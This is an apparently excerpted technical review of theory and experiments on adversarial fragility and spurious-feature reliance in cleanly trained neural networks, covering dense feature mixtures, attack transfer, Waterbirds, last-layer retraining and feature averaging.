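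The second property holds even with unlimited data. The push towards Mw* appears in the average gradient over the data distribution, so more examples make it more exact. This rules out overfitting as the cause of the fragility in this setting, unlike in Nakkiran's black and white images, where wrong labels forced the network to learn exceptions.

The budget √d/k² follows from the size of the mixture. A perturbation of length τ along the dense direction has a dot product of about τ√d with Mw*. Multiplying by the coefficient k/d gives a shift of τk/√d in each neuron. About k neurons are on, so the output shifts by τk²/√d, which reaches 1 when τ = √d/k².

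### The numbers for 10,000 features

Consider an example with d = 10,000 features, of which k = 27 are active in each input. Every entry of w* is 1, as are all the constants in the theorems that the proof does not specify. Each active feature then has a strength of 1/√27, or about 0.19, and each mixture coefficient is 27/10,000 = 0.0027. The network's typical output on a clean input is near 1. This ignores what the threshold subtracts from the active neurons, which would only make the output smaller and easier to overturn.

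Now suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.19 along the dense direction, pointing away from the correct label. Spread over 10,000 features, it changes each one by 0.0019. For a single active neuron, the sizes are:

| **Part of the neuron's weights** | **Response to a clean input** | **Shift from the perturbation** |
|---|---|---|
| Its own feature, coefficient 1 | 0.19 | 0.0019 |
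| The mixture, coefficient 0.0027 on every feature | about 0.0027 | 0.052 |

The mixture adds up 10,000 changes of 0.0019 each, about 19 in total, and multiplies the sum by 0.0027. This shifts each neuron by 0.052 and all 27 by a total of about 1.4, enough to reverse a typical output. Without the mixtures, the 27 neurons would shift by a total of only about 0.05.

The threshold explains the difference. It is meant to block changes in the 9,973 inactive features, and it does keep their neurons off. But each of the 27 active neurons also includes a small amount of every feature in its mixture, so the blocked changes still have an effect through these neurons. In this example, the mixtures multiply the effect of the perturbation by k, or 27.

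The comparison makes the network without mixtures look more robust than it is, because an attacker could choose a better perturbation against it. Spreading the same length of 0.19 over only the 27 active features would change each of them by 0.037 and the output by about 1. The mixtures reduce the length of the shortest successful attack. Shifting the output by 1 takes a length of about 0.14 with mixtures and 0.19 without them. This modest gap widens quickly as k grows. With 90 active features, the lengths would be about 0.012 and 0.105. The theorems concern the limit of large d, where the gap grows without bound if k stays clearly above d^(1/3).

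### Why the clean loss leaves the mixture alone

On a clean input, the mixture contributes about 0.0027 to a neuron's response of 0.19. In the example, the dense direction has length 100, but its dot product with a typical input is only about 1, so the two are almost at right angles. Microsoft Research similarly describes the mixture as correlating strongly with the average of the inputs but only weakly with any particular one.

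The mixture's small contribution also usually has the correct sign, because ⟨w*, z⟩ has the sign of the label. Over 27 neurons, it moves the output about 0.07 toward the correct label. Removing the mixtures would therefore slightly increase the clean loss, so gradient descent keeps them. Weight decay limits their size, but it shrinks the useful features at the same rate.

Testing on noisy inputs would not reveal them either. A random perturbation of length 0.19 is nearly at right angles to the dense direction, as almost any two directions are in 10,000 dimensions. Through the mixtures, it shifts the output by about 0.014, a hundredth of the shift from an equally long perturbation along Mw*. Only a search for the worst-case perturbation would reveal the problem. Adversarial training includes such a search, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it removes most of the mixture.

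### Why one attack can fool several networks

If two networks train on the same kind of data from different random starts, a given feature will probably belong to different neurons in each. The dense direction is the same in both, because it depends only on the features and the labelling function, so a perturbation along −y·Mw* fools both. This perturbation is also the same for every input of a class, so the attacker needs to find it only once. Kumano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a theory in which perturbations follow a weighted sum of the training images.

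In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that fits this account. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. From 20 images of one class, they computed a single perturbation that made one or more of the networks choose a particular wrong class. When they perturbed the pixels, the attack succeeded on the other networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. When they instead perturbed the outputs of a hidden layer, the attack worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others.

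They also proved a simple version of this result. Two networks can compute the same function even if the hidden layer of one is a randomly rotated copy of the other's. Any attack on the pixels then does equal harm to both. An attack designed for the first network's hidden layer keeps, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) of its strength when applied to the second's, where H is the number of hidden dimensions, and it may push the second network in either direction. For 512 dimensions, that is about 3.5%.

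The experiment does not test the dense mixture itself, because any fragile direction that comes from the data would transfer in the same way. The perturbations were also large. Gupta and colleagues used limits of at least 0.25 per pixel value, about eight times the common limit of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD attacks transferred only weakly between cleanly trained classifiers with different architectures, and that the classifiers' sensitivities to attack had almost nothing in common. This fits less well with the idea that every cleanly trained network contains the same strong dense direction, because attacks on one network should then easily fool the rest. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the similarity between sensitivities was consistently positive and attacks transferred better.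 *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 architectures, likewise found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than attacks built on cleanly trained ones, at least when the targets were adversarially trained too.

The theory is consistent with part of this. An attack on a network without mixtures has to change the features themselves, which also affects other networks that use those features. But attacks transfer weakly between clean networks, which suggests that a direction they all share accounts for only part of their fragility. The proof assumes that all the networks have the same architecture and are trained on the same simple data, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how large that part is in practice.

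### Two causes: gradient descent and sparse data

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the dense mixtures to the training algorithm and the structure of the data together. The algorithm matters because a robust network of the same form exists and fits the clean data equally well. Gradient descent does not reach that network because each step adds a little of the dense direction.

This result falls between two common views of large networks, which Microsoft Research contrasts. One is that networks are fragile because they are complex and fit the data in an overly complicated way, and the other is that only complex networks can be robust. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers and several other simple models cannot withstand perturbations of the relevant size, however they are trained. Robustness therefore requires some complexity, but clean training does not use that complexity well.

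Two other proofs support the view that the training algorithm is at fault, and neither relies on hand-set thresholds. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that in certain settings gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, drives two-layer ReLU networks towards fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. The proof concerns attacks on the training examples and requires these examples to be nearly at right angles to one another, so there must be fewer examples than input dimensions.

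*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions. In its data, the inputs form several clusters, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, so the distances between them are also of order √d. Gradient flow trains both layers, including the output weights and thresholds. Once the training loss is low enough, the network is heading towards a solution that classifies new inputs well but that a perturbation much shorter than √d can fool. Another network of the same kind would withstand perturbations of order √d. As with Mw*, the perturbation depends only on the data distribution, and it works across inputs and trained networks. The result holds for any width.

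Both proofs use a known property of gradient flow instead of dense mixtures. Gradient flow tends towards solutions that satisfy the conditions for the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a fixed margin. Two different methods therefore lead to similar conclusions, which is good evidence that fragility does not depend on one peculiar setup. How gradient descent leads to particular weights is less settled. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives an overlapping account, in which neurons average useful features.

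The second cause, sparse data, explains how the mixture can be harmless on clean inputs but harmful under attack. A clean input contains only k of the d features, so the mixture sums only a few terms, but an attacker can perturb all d. This difference would vanish if every feature were always active. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), a related theoretical study, calls sparse coding a key assumption for this reason. If all features were active, they would add to the adversarial loss together, and the network would not need to separate them into different neurons.

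The clusters of Frei and colleagues are extremely sparse in a loose sense, since each input contains only one cluster centre. Their result therefore independently supports the role of the algorithm, but it does not show that the same thing would happen with dense data.

### How far the proof reaches

Three of its simplifications concern how the features and the network are set up.

The features are orthogonal, and there are exactly as many of them as input dimensions, so changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Gorton and Lewis trace adversarial examples to interference between overlapping features, which this setup excludes. A real network could contain both dense mixtures and interfering features, and a perturbation that looks like noise would not be enough to distinguish the two.

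Allen-Zhu and Li's proof keeps the output weights fixed, but the main argument probably doesn't depend on this. If a neuron had a negative output weight, its gradient steps would change sign, and it would gather a small multiple of −Mw*. The negative output weight would then reverse the sign again, so the neuron would push the output in the same direction as the other neurons' mixtures do. A full proof without fixed output weights would also have to track how those weights change during training.

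The hand-raised thresholds are harder to dismiss, because the estimate of k/d assumes that a neuron is on only when its own feature is present. Gradient descent might leave the threshold too low for that, and the neuron would then respond to many other inputs and pick up the features in different proportions. Frei and colleagues let training set the thresholds and still found fragile networks, but their theorem does not show that each neuron consists of one feature plus a small mixture.

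A further restriction is that k, the number of active features per image, must lie within a range that depends on d. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the range would be about 15 to 55. Below it, changing the active features directly takes a smaller perturbation than exploiting the mixtures, so the mixtures are not the weakest point. Above it, the mixture in each neuron would be longer than the neuron's own feature and would no longer be negligible on clean inputs. Nobody has a list of the true features of photographs, so nobody can check directly whether the number active in each photograph falls within the range.

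Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of the effect in networks trained on real images. Microsoft Research reports that perturbations against cleanly trained networks looked like random noise, as expected if they followed a sum of very many features. This is weak evidence, because most explanations of adversarial examples predict noise-like perturbations. The researchers considered their findings provisional and hoped to extend the theory to deeper networks. They also noted that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so the mixtures that clean training builds from them may have properties besides being dense.

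## Does clean training learn the biases of its dataset?

Allen-Zhu and Li's model has no spurious features, because every feature in it helps to determine the label. Photographs, however, can contain spurious features. To measure how much a classifier relies on a misleading pattern, researchers build datasets in which they know the pattern and can break its correlation with the label at test time.

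### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds, a dataset for training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, by pasting birds from one photo collection onto scenes from another. About 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background in the 4,795 training images, but only half do in the test set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of class and background.

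Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports all four for a cleanly trained ResNet-50:

| **Group** | **Training images** | **Test accuracy** |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

Overall accuracy on this test set was 85.8%. If the groups had the same proportions as in training, the same per-group accuracies would give 97.0% overall, so a test set with the same bias as the training set would hide most of the problem.

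Worst-group accuracy varies a lot between runs of the same architecture. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0%, and Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured 74.6% in *HSFM*. A network that used only the background would score zero on both mismatched groups, so these networks evidently use the bird as well. Waterbirds is also an imperfect test, because its images are composites and some of its labels are wrong.

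### Backgrounds in ImageNet

ImageNet-9 tests for a naturally occurring bias, the link between an image's background and its label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and fish, with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They cut the objects out of the test images and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class, so it carries no information about the label.

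Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing either with the original photographs, because both contain the rough edges that cutting and pasting leaves. Xiao and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on the images that belong to the nine classes:

| **Test images** | **Trained on the nine classes** | **Trained on all of ImageNet** |
|---|---|---|
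| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same: background link kept | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand: background link broken | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only, object removed | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Breaking the link between background and class lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 points and the second's by 6.0. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy on the last row. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the reliance on backgrounds. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points in a separate test, and adding more images of the same classes hardly narrowed it. Adversarial training did not help either.

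They also estimate that a network trained on the original images needs the background to classify about 35% of them. That is probably too high, because it counts every image that the network gets right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, including errors caused by the pasting itself.

### Why the background comes first

Sagawa and colleagues also stopped clean training on Waterbirds after a few passes over the data. Average accuracy, weighted as in the training set, was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network had learned to use little besides the background. Training to the end raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%.

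One reason is that the background predicts 95% of the labels. Another is that networks prefer features that are easy to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The Dominoes dataset shows this preference. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify in its bottom half, such as a car or a truck. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images in which both halves predicted the label perfectly. On test images where the halves disagreed, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks had followed the digit, even though the bottom half was just as informative in training.

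LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that it arises in a simple case. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches of examples. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The other d − 3 numbers are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, using new examples at every step.

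At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to zero and all examples have about the same influence, so the gradient for the weight on xᵢ depends mainly on the average of y·xᵢ. This average is 1 − 2λ for x₃, or 0.9 if λ is 0.05. It is zero for x₁ and x₂ because neither predicts the label on its own. The network can learn XOR only through a weaker effect that depends on which inputs activate a neuron.

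The weight on x₃ therefore grows exponentially from a large head start, and the network's answer soon equals x₃ on nearly every input. From then on, the examples that fit the shortcut have a small loss, so they barely change the weights. The exceptions still have a large loss, but there are too few of them for the network to learn XOR.

The theorem covers roughly log(d)/η steps at learning rate η. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a large constant C, the trained network then has

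- accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on inputs where x₃ agrees with the label;
- accuracy of at most d^(−C) on inputs where it disagrees.

Without the shortcut, about the same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR.

The main limit is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero as d grows. In Waterbirds it is a fixed 5%. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. In the calculation, the XOR part of the weights grows at the rate

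2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. Rarer exceptions thus delay XOR by a factor of about three. So the proof establishes that the shortcut comes first, but it doesn't show that the shortcut wins permanently. It also leaves out memorisation, because no example appears twice, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted every Waterbirds training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

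### Predicting which feature wins

It is easy to say afterwards that the winning feature was the simpler one. Recent experiments on text tried to predict the winner in advance. The researchers chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, and code or prose. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It followed the language. They did the same for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a single number, its strength s, chosen so that

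average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

on texts where features A and B disagree. Log-odds measure how strongly the classifier prefers one answer, and the strengths work much like chess ratings. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted its winner 92.4% of the time when training adjusted the whole model. For a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%. Language was among the strongest features, and whether the text contained lies was among the weakest.

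For the linear classifier, there is a simple explanation. Suppose feature A shifts the average activations by a vector u in one class and −u in the other, and feature B shifts them by v and −v. The classifier's weights then point roughly along u + v. A text with A's value from the first class and B's from the second has activations near u − v, so its score is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

and the feature that moves the activations further wins. Activation differences predicted the outcome less well when training changed the whole model.

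Which feature is stronger can depend on how the features are paired. When confident, happy texts formed one class and hedged, sad texts the other, the model learned mood. When the researchers swapped the moods, it learned confidence. When they added examples of one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the model classified the other combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

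The experimenters had AI agents run most of this work, did not review the code in detail, and estimated about an 80% chance that their overall account is right. The tests used perfectly correlated features in text, so they don't rank backgrounds against birds, but they suggest that competition between features is regular enough for such a ranking to exist.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on the background may not have learned what birds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing networks trained on Waterbirds the same test birds on a plain grey background. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the ordinary test images to 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds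 against grey scored 95.5%, slightly higher than either.

They also found that the network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background can therefore outweigh a bird that the network has recognised.

This suggested a repair that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. Kirichenko and colleagues kept all the layers of a cleanly trained network except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features below it. They replaced that layer with one fitted by logistic regression on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each balanced sample contains only 532. They penalized large weights to help reduce the new layer's reliance on irrelevant features, and averaged the weights fitted on ten such samples.

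Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops using a cue that usually works. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and 1% of the training images show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on birds, because they started with weights from ImageNet, which includes at least 52 classes of birds. Dominoes is a harder test, since its networks started from random weights. When 95% or 99% of the digits matched the label, a new last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy that the bottom half allows. When all the digits matched, the new layer still did well on bottom halves that showed digits or clothes, but not on those that showed cars and trucks. A network can therefore fail to learn a core feature properly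 if the shortcut always matches the label and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

Later work confirms the basic result. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.9% to 92.6% with the same method. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared clean training with group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training to reduce the loss of the worst group. Group DRO first scored 90.6% and clean training 68.8%, but after both networks received a new last layer, group DRO scored 90.0% and clean training 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly changed how the network weighted its features, with little effect on which features it learned.

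The balanced images are essential to last-layer retraining. Earlier researchers had reported gains even from held-out images with the same bias as the training set, which would mean that retraining favours core features by itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no improvement when the held-out images really had the same group proportions as the training set. The gains came from a better balance between groups, sometimes introduced indirectly by balancing the classes or giving more weight to misclassified images.

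It is more doubtful that a new last layer is enough. Le and colleagues tried it on photographs of skin lesions, in which nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had coloured patches beside them. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when both were present. A new last layer can change such a neuron's weight, but it cannot separate the two responses. The evidence about neurons comes from heat maps of a few examples, which Le and colleagues treat with caution.

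Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point to another weakness: useful information can be lost before the last layer. When they fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard datasets.

The repair also requires someone to know the bias and find enough exceptions to it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared last-layer retraining and other corrections on small datasets with very strong correlations. The validation data contained too few exceptions for them to choose a model or its settings reliably. Group labels were also hard to obtain, because people often cannot supply them and an automated tool struggled to find the groups.

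### Large shortcuts and small perturbations

The backgrounds in these datasets are robust features under typical perturbation budgets. In a kind of attack, Xiao and colleagues found a background for 87.5% of objects that made the network predict the background's class. But they searched over whole backgrounds, so the result doesn't show which features an attack would exploit if it could change pixels by only a few brightness levels.

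Kumar came a little closer by blurring the Waterbirds training images enough to remove fine detail but keep broad shapes and colours. Blurring changed the trained network's answer for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar attributes this to the network memorising the mismatched examples one by one, which left its answers for them fragile. Blurring may also have erased the details of the bird and left the background intact, which would mean that the core feature was fragile and the spurious feature was robust.

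This was a single run on one dataset, and blur is not a worst-case perturbation. A classifier could rely heavily on lakes even if the directions an attacker exploits come mostly from the birds. Testing this would require attacking such a network and checking whether the successful perturbations resemble the background or the bird.

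## Is the fragile part of a neuron spurious or only dense?

A cleanly trained network can misclassify an image because of a tiny perturbation, or because a landbird appears in front of a lake. The two failures may have the same cause. Clean training strengthens any feature that correlates with the label on average, so the dense mixture of features that an attacker exploits might be another bias learned from the dataset. Alternatively, the features in the mixture may all be truly relevant to the label, and the mixture may do harm only because it contains a little of each of thousands of them.

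If the fragile part of a neuron is spurious, a network without it should perform better when image backgrounds change. If it is only dense, removing it defends against attackers but may have no other benefit.

Some of the wording in *Feature Purification* favours the view that the fragile part is spurious. Allen-Zhu and Li write that the gradient will "bias towards the direction that correlates with the labeling function". The resulting direction is also the same in every network trained on such data, as one would expect of a dataset bias.

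### Every feature in the sparse coding model counts

In their model, however, every feature helps to determine the label, which is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, and the dense direction Mw* consists only of these features.

A stricter test is whether any change in the data could break the link between Mw* and the label while the labelling function stays the same. On an input without noise, the dot product of Mw* with the input is exactly ⟨w*, z⟩, so its sign is always the label. This would hold even if some features became more common or others always occurred together. A lake background fails this test because photographs of ducks on lawns would break its link with the label "bird".

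The correct labelling rule can mislead a network because the mixture adds up thousands of traces that are too faint to count as features. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the attacker changes each feature by 0.0019. These changes add up to 19, while ⟨w*, z⟩ is typically about 1 on a clean input. If one applied the labelling formula to the perturbed numbers, the label would change and the network's answer would be correct. Allen-Zhu and Li count that answer as an error because the label belongs to the original z, in which a feature is either absent or has a strength of at least 1/√k, here 0.19, so anything fainter is noise.

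Gradient descent adds the dense direction even when that direction is useless as a classifier. If the noise in each input is as strong as the features, no linear classifier can label even clean inputs well, yet clean training still accumulates the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li report that this would happen even if every neuron started as a single pure feature. Each step follows the average correlation with the label, whether or not the finished network can use that correlation. The first reading therefore correctly describes how the mixture enters the weights, although in this model it is wrong about what the mixture contains.

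### Adding a feature that does not count

The same gradient argument suggests what would happen to a spurious feature. The example below is only an illustration, because it breaks the theorems' assumptions that every coordinate of z is rare, independent of the others and relevant to the label.

Keep the 10,000 features, of which 27 are active in each input, and add one coordinate that has no effect on the label. It is active in half the examples with a size of 0.19, and its sign agrees with the label 95% of the time. Its average product with the label is

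0.5 × 0.19 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.086

A true feature is active in only 0.27% of the examples. Even then, 26 other features also influence the label, so its sign agrees with the label only about 57.8% of the time. Its average product with the label is

0.0027 × 0.19 × (0.578 − 0.422) ≈ 0.00008

The spurious coordinate is therefore about 1,000 times as strongly linked to the label as any one true feature, mostly because it is 185 times as common and partly because it predicts the label more reliably.

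Early in training, the network is about equally wrong on every example, so the average gradient step is proportional to these products. The step moves the weights about 1,000 times as far towards the spurious coordinate as towards any one true feature, and about 11 times as far as towards the whole dense direction (scaled to length 1).

Suppose a neuron has specialised in one true feature and is on only when that feature is present. Among those examples, the feature's average product with the label is 0.19 × 0.156, or about 0.03. The spurious coordinate's is still 0.086, so the neuron gains almost three times as much of the spurious coordinate as of its own feature. The spurious coordinate soon takes over the whole neuron, which then responds whenever that coordinate is active. This happens in half of all examples, and nearly all of them lack the original feature. A true feature in the dense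 mixture never comes close to taking over a neuron in this way, because its coefficient stays near 0.0027.

The growth slows once the network fits the 95% of examples where the coordinate agrees with the label. Similarly, in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the weight on the shortcut keeps rising, but more slowly.

Two further theorems support the idea that a strong spurious feature wins early. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied images made of patches. One patch contains a core feature of strength β_c, another a spurious feature of strength β_s, and the rest contain noise. In their two-layer network, the weight on each feature grows in proportion to its own square, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples,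 it wins the race when

β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1)

With α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature. The theorem itself covers spurious features much stronger than that. At the end of the period the theorem covers, the weights on the core feature have barely moved from their random start, and the network misclassifies every example whose label disagrees with the spurious feature.

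*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) contains a related result. If the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its strength than the core feature, it almost entirely determines the network's output early in training, even when the core feature is the better predictor.

A spurious feature that has its own neurons may also withstand small perturbations. In the example, reversing the added coordinate takes a change of more than 0.19, while a perturbation of length 0.14 is enough to overturn the original network's prediction through its dense mixtures. The margin is narrow, and an attacker could fake the coordinate with a smaller change where it is absent. But the required change grows with the strength of the feature. At a strength of 1, a perturbation of 0.14 would be much too small to reverse the coordinate, and a lake that fills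 half a photograph is probably closer to this case.

A feature can also be both spurious and dense, so finding that a perturbation is dense doesn't show whether it is spurious. Suppose that, instead of one strong coordinate, the data contain 10,000 irrelevant ones, each as rare and as weakly linked to the label as a true feature. The product of each one with the label averages 0.00008, so gradient descent should treat them the same way as the true features, and half of the resulting mixture is spurious. Together, the 27 or so that are active in an input would predict its label about 79% of the time. Traces of JPEG compression could plausibly work like this in real images.

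### Neurons that learn the average of a class

Research on clustered data reaches a similar conclusion. It builds on the proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that gradient flow can lead to fragile networks. For m training inputs of length √d, they showed that a single perturbation with length of order √(d/m) reverses the network's answer on all of them. This perturbation points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. In their experiments, it also reversed the answer on almost all examples in datasets too large for the proof to cover.

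Frei and colleagues replaced the single inputs with k clusters. The perturbation then points along the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, and its length is of order √(d/k). When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust to perturbations of order √d on the same data.

Neither proof shows what each neuron contains. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) conjectured that ReLU neurons learn the average of all the cluster centres in a class. *Feature Averaging* (Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li) proved this for networks with fixed output weights.

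Their data consist of k clusters with centres μ₁ to μ_k, each of length √d and at right angles to the others. Every input is a centre plus random noise. Each cluster belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. In the network, half of the ReLU neurons add to the output and the other half subtract from it. Theorem 4.5 states that after enough steps of gradient descent, the weights of every adding neuron are close to

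λ·(sum of μⱼ/d over the clusters in class +1)

where λ is the same for all neurons. The subtracting neurons contain the same kind of sum for class −1. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect, but robust accuracy is nearly zero for perturbations of order √(d/k).

The averaging happens because the initial weights are tiny. After one step, every adding neuron responds to every training example in class +1. Each later step adds a multiple of each of these examples to the neuron's weights. The proof shows that the network fits all the examples about equally well throughout training, so these multiples stay nearly equal. Since the clusters also contain similar numbers of examples, the contribution of each cluster centre in the class to the neuron's weights grows at about the same rate.

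Here the whole neuron is a mixture, whereas in *Feature Purification* the mixture is only a small part of the neuron. Training also sets the thresholds here, and leaves them close to zero. Whether a neuron divides into a pure feature and a small mixture may therefore depend on raising the thresholds by hand, although the two models also use different data.

The fragile radius follows from a short calculation. Ignore the noise, set λ = 1 and take an input at the centre μ₁ of class +1. The adding neurons respond with 1 and the subtracting ones with 0. An attacker now subtracts a fraction ε of every centre in class +1 and adds the same fraction of every centre in class −1. With k/2 clusters in each class, the two responses become

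1 − εk/2 and εk/2

and they are equal when ε = 1/k. The perturbation combines k pieces at right angles, each of length √d/k, so its total length is √k·√d/k, or √(d/k).

A network with a separate neuron for each centre can filter out most of these small changes. Min and Vidal calculated that, with a suitable activation function, it withstands any perturbation shorter than about 0.71√d. No classifier could do better, because that is half the distance between two centres. With 100 clusters, the averaging network fails at a perturbation of 0.1√d, about a seventh as long.

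The average is no more spurious here than in the sparse coding model, since every centre determines the label of its cluster. If the test data came from only one cluster, the averaging network would still label nearly all of them correctly, because its total error rate on the original mixture is far too small for it to be failing on any one cluster. Its accuracy would therefore stay high however often each cluster occurred, even though an attacker could reverse almost every answer.

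Averaging could make a network more dependent on a spurious feature that the clusters share, though the theorem does not cover this case. For example, a dataset might contain 100 species of waterbird and 100 of landbird, each with its own pattern of length 1. Every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, and each background is a pattern of length 0.1. When a neuron averages the waterbirds, each species pattern shrinks to a hundredth of its length, but the water pattern keeps its full length because every image contains it. The neuron then responds to a waterbird on water with 0.01 from the species pattern and 0.01 from the water. If the same bird appears on land, the waterbird neuron responds to the bird with 0.01 and the landbird neuron responds to the land with 0.01, so a background a tenth as strong as the bird is enough to cancel it out.

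### Finer labels

If neurons average clusters because the clusters share a label, giving each cluster its own label should prevent the averaging. *Feature Averaging* proves this for the same data (Theorem 4.7). The network is trained to predict each input's cluster, and the final prediction is whichever of the two original classes has the higher total probability across its clusters. With these labels, gradient descent gives each neuron a single cluster's centre, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

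Finer labels do not guarantee robustness on their own. In one constructed network, the neuron for cluster j contains μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. On a clean input, the correct neuron responds with about 2d and the other neurons of the class with about d, so the network identifies nearly every cluster correctly. It still fails at a perturbation of order √(d/k). Gradient descent happens to find the robust solution when the labels are fine and the fragile one when they are coarse.

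The experiments used CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. The researchers took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only the new layers. When they trained with the two group labels, each neuron's weights were about equally similar to the average features of all five classes in its group. With the original ten labels, each neuron mainly matched one class. This supports the theory for the last layers, but the pre-trained network already separated the images by class, so the result does not show that earlier layers also average features.

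They also trained whole ResNet-18 networks from scratch, on the two CIFAR-10 groups and on odd and even digits in MNIST. For each dataset, they trained networks with either two labels or ten, then tested them on the same two-way task. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy as the perturbations grew, under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Ten labels are not enough to make a network robust, however. The CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on clean images also had ten labels, and its robust accuracy was 0.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The comparison is rough because telling ten classes apart is harder than telling two groups apart, but averaging across the ten classes can explain only part of the fragility. A network might also average within a class, for example over breeds of dog or views of a car, in which case making it robust would take much finer labels.

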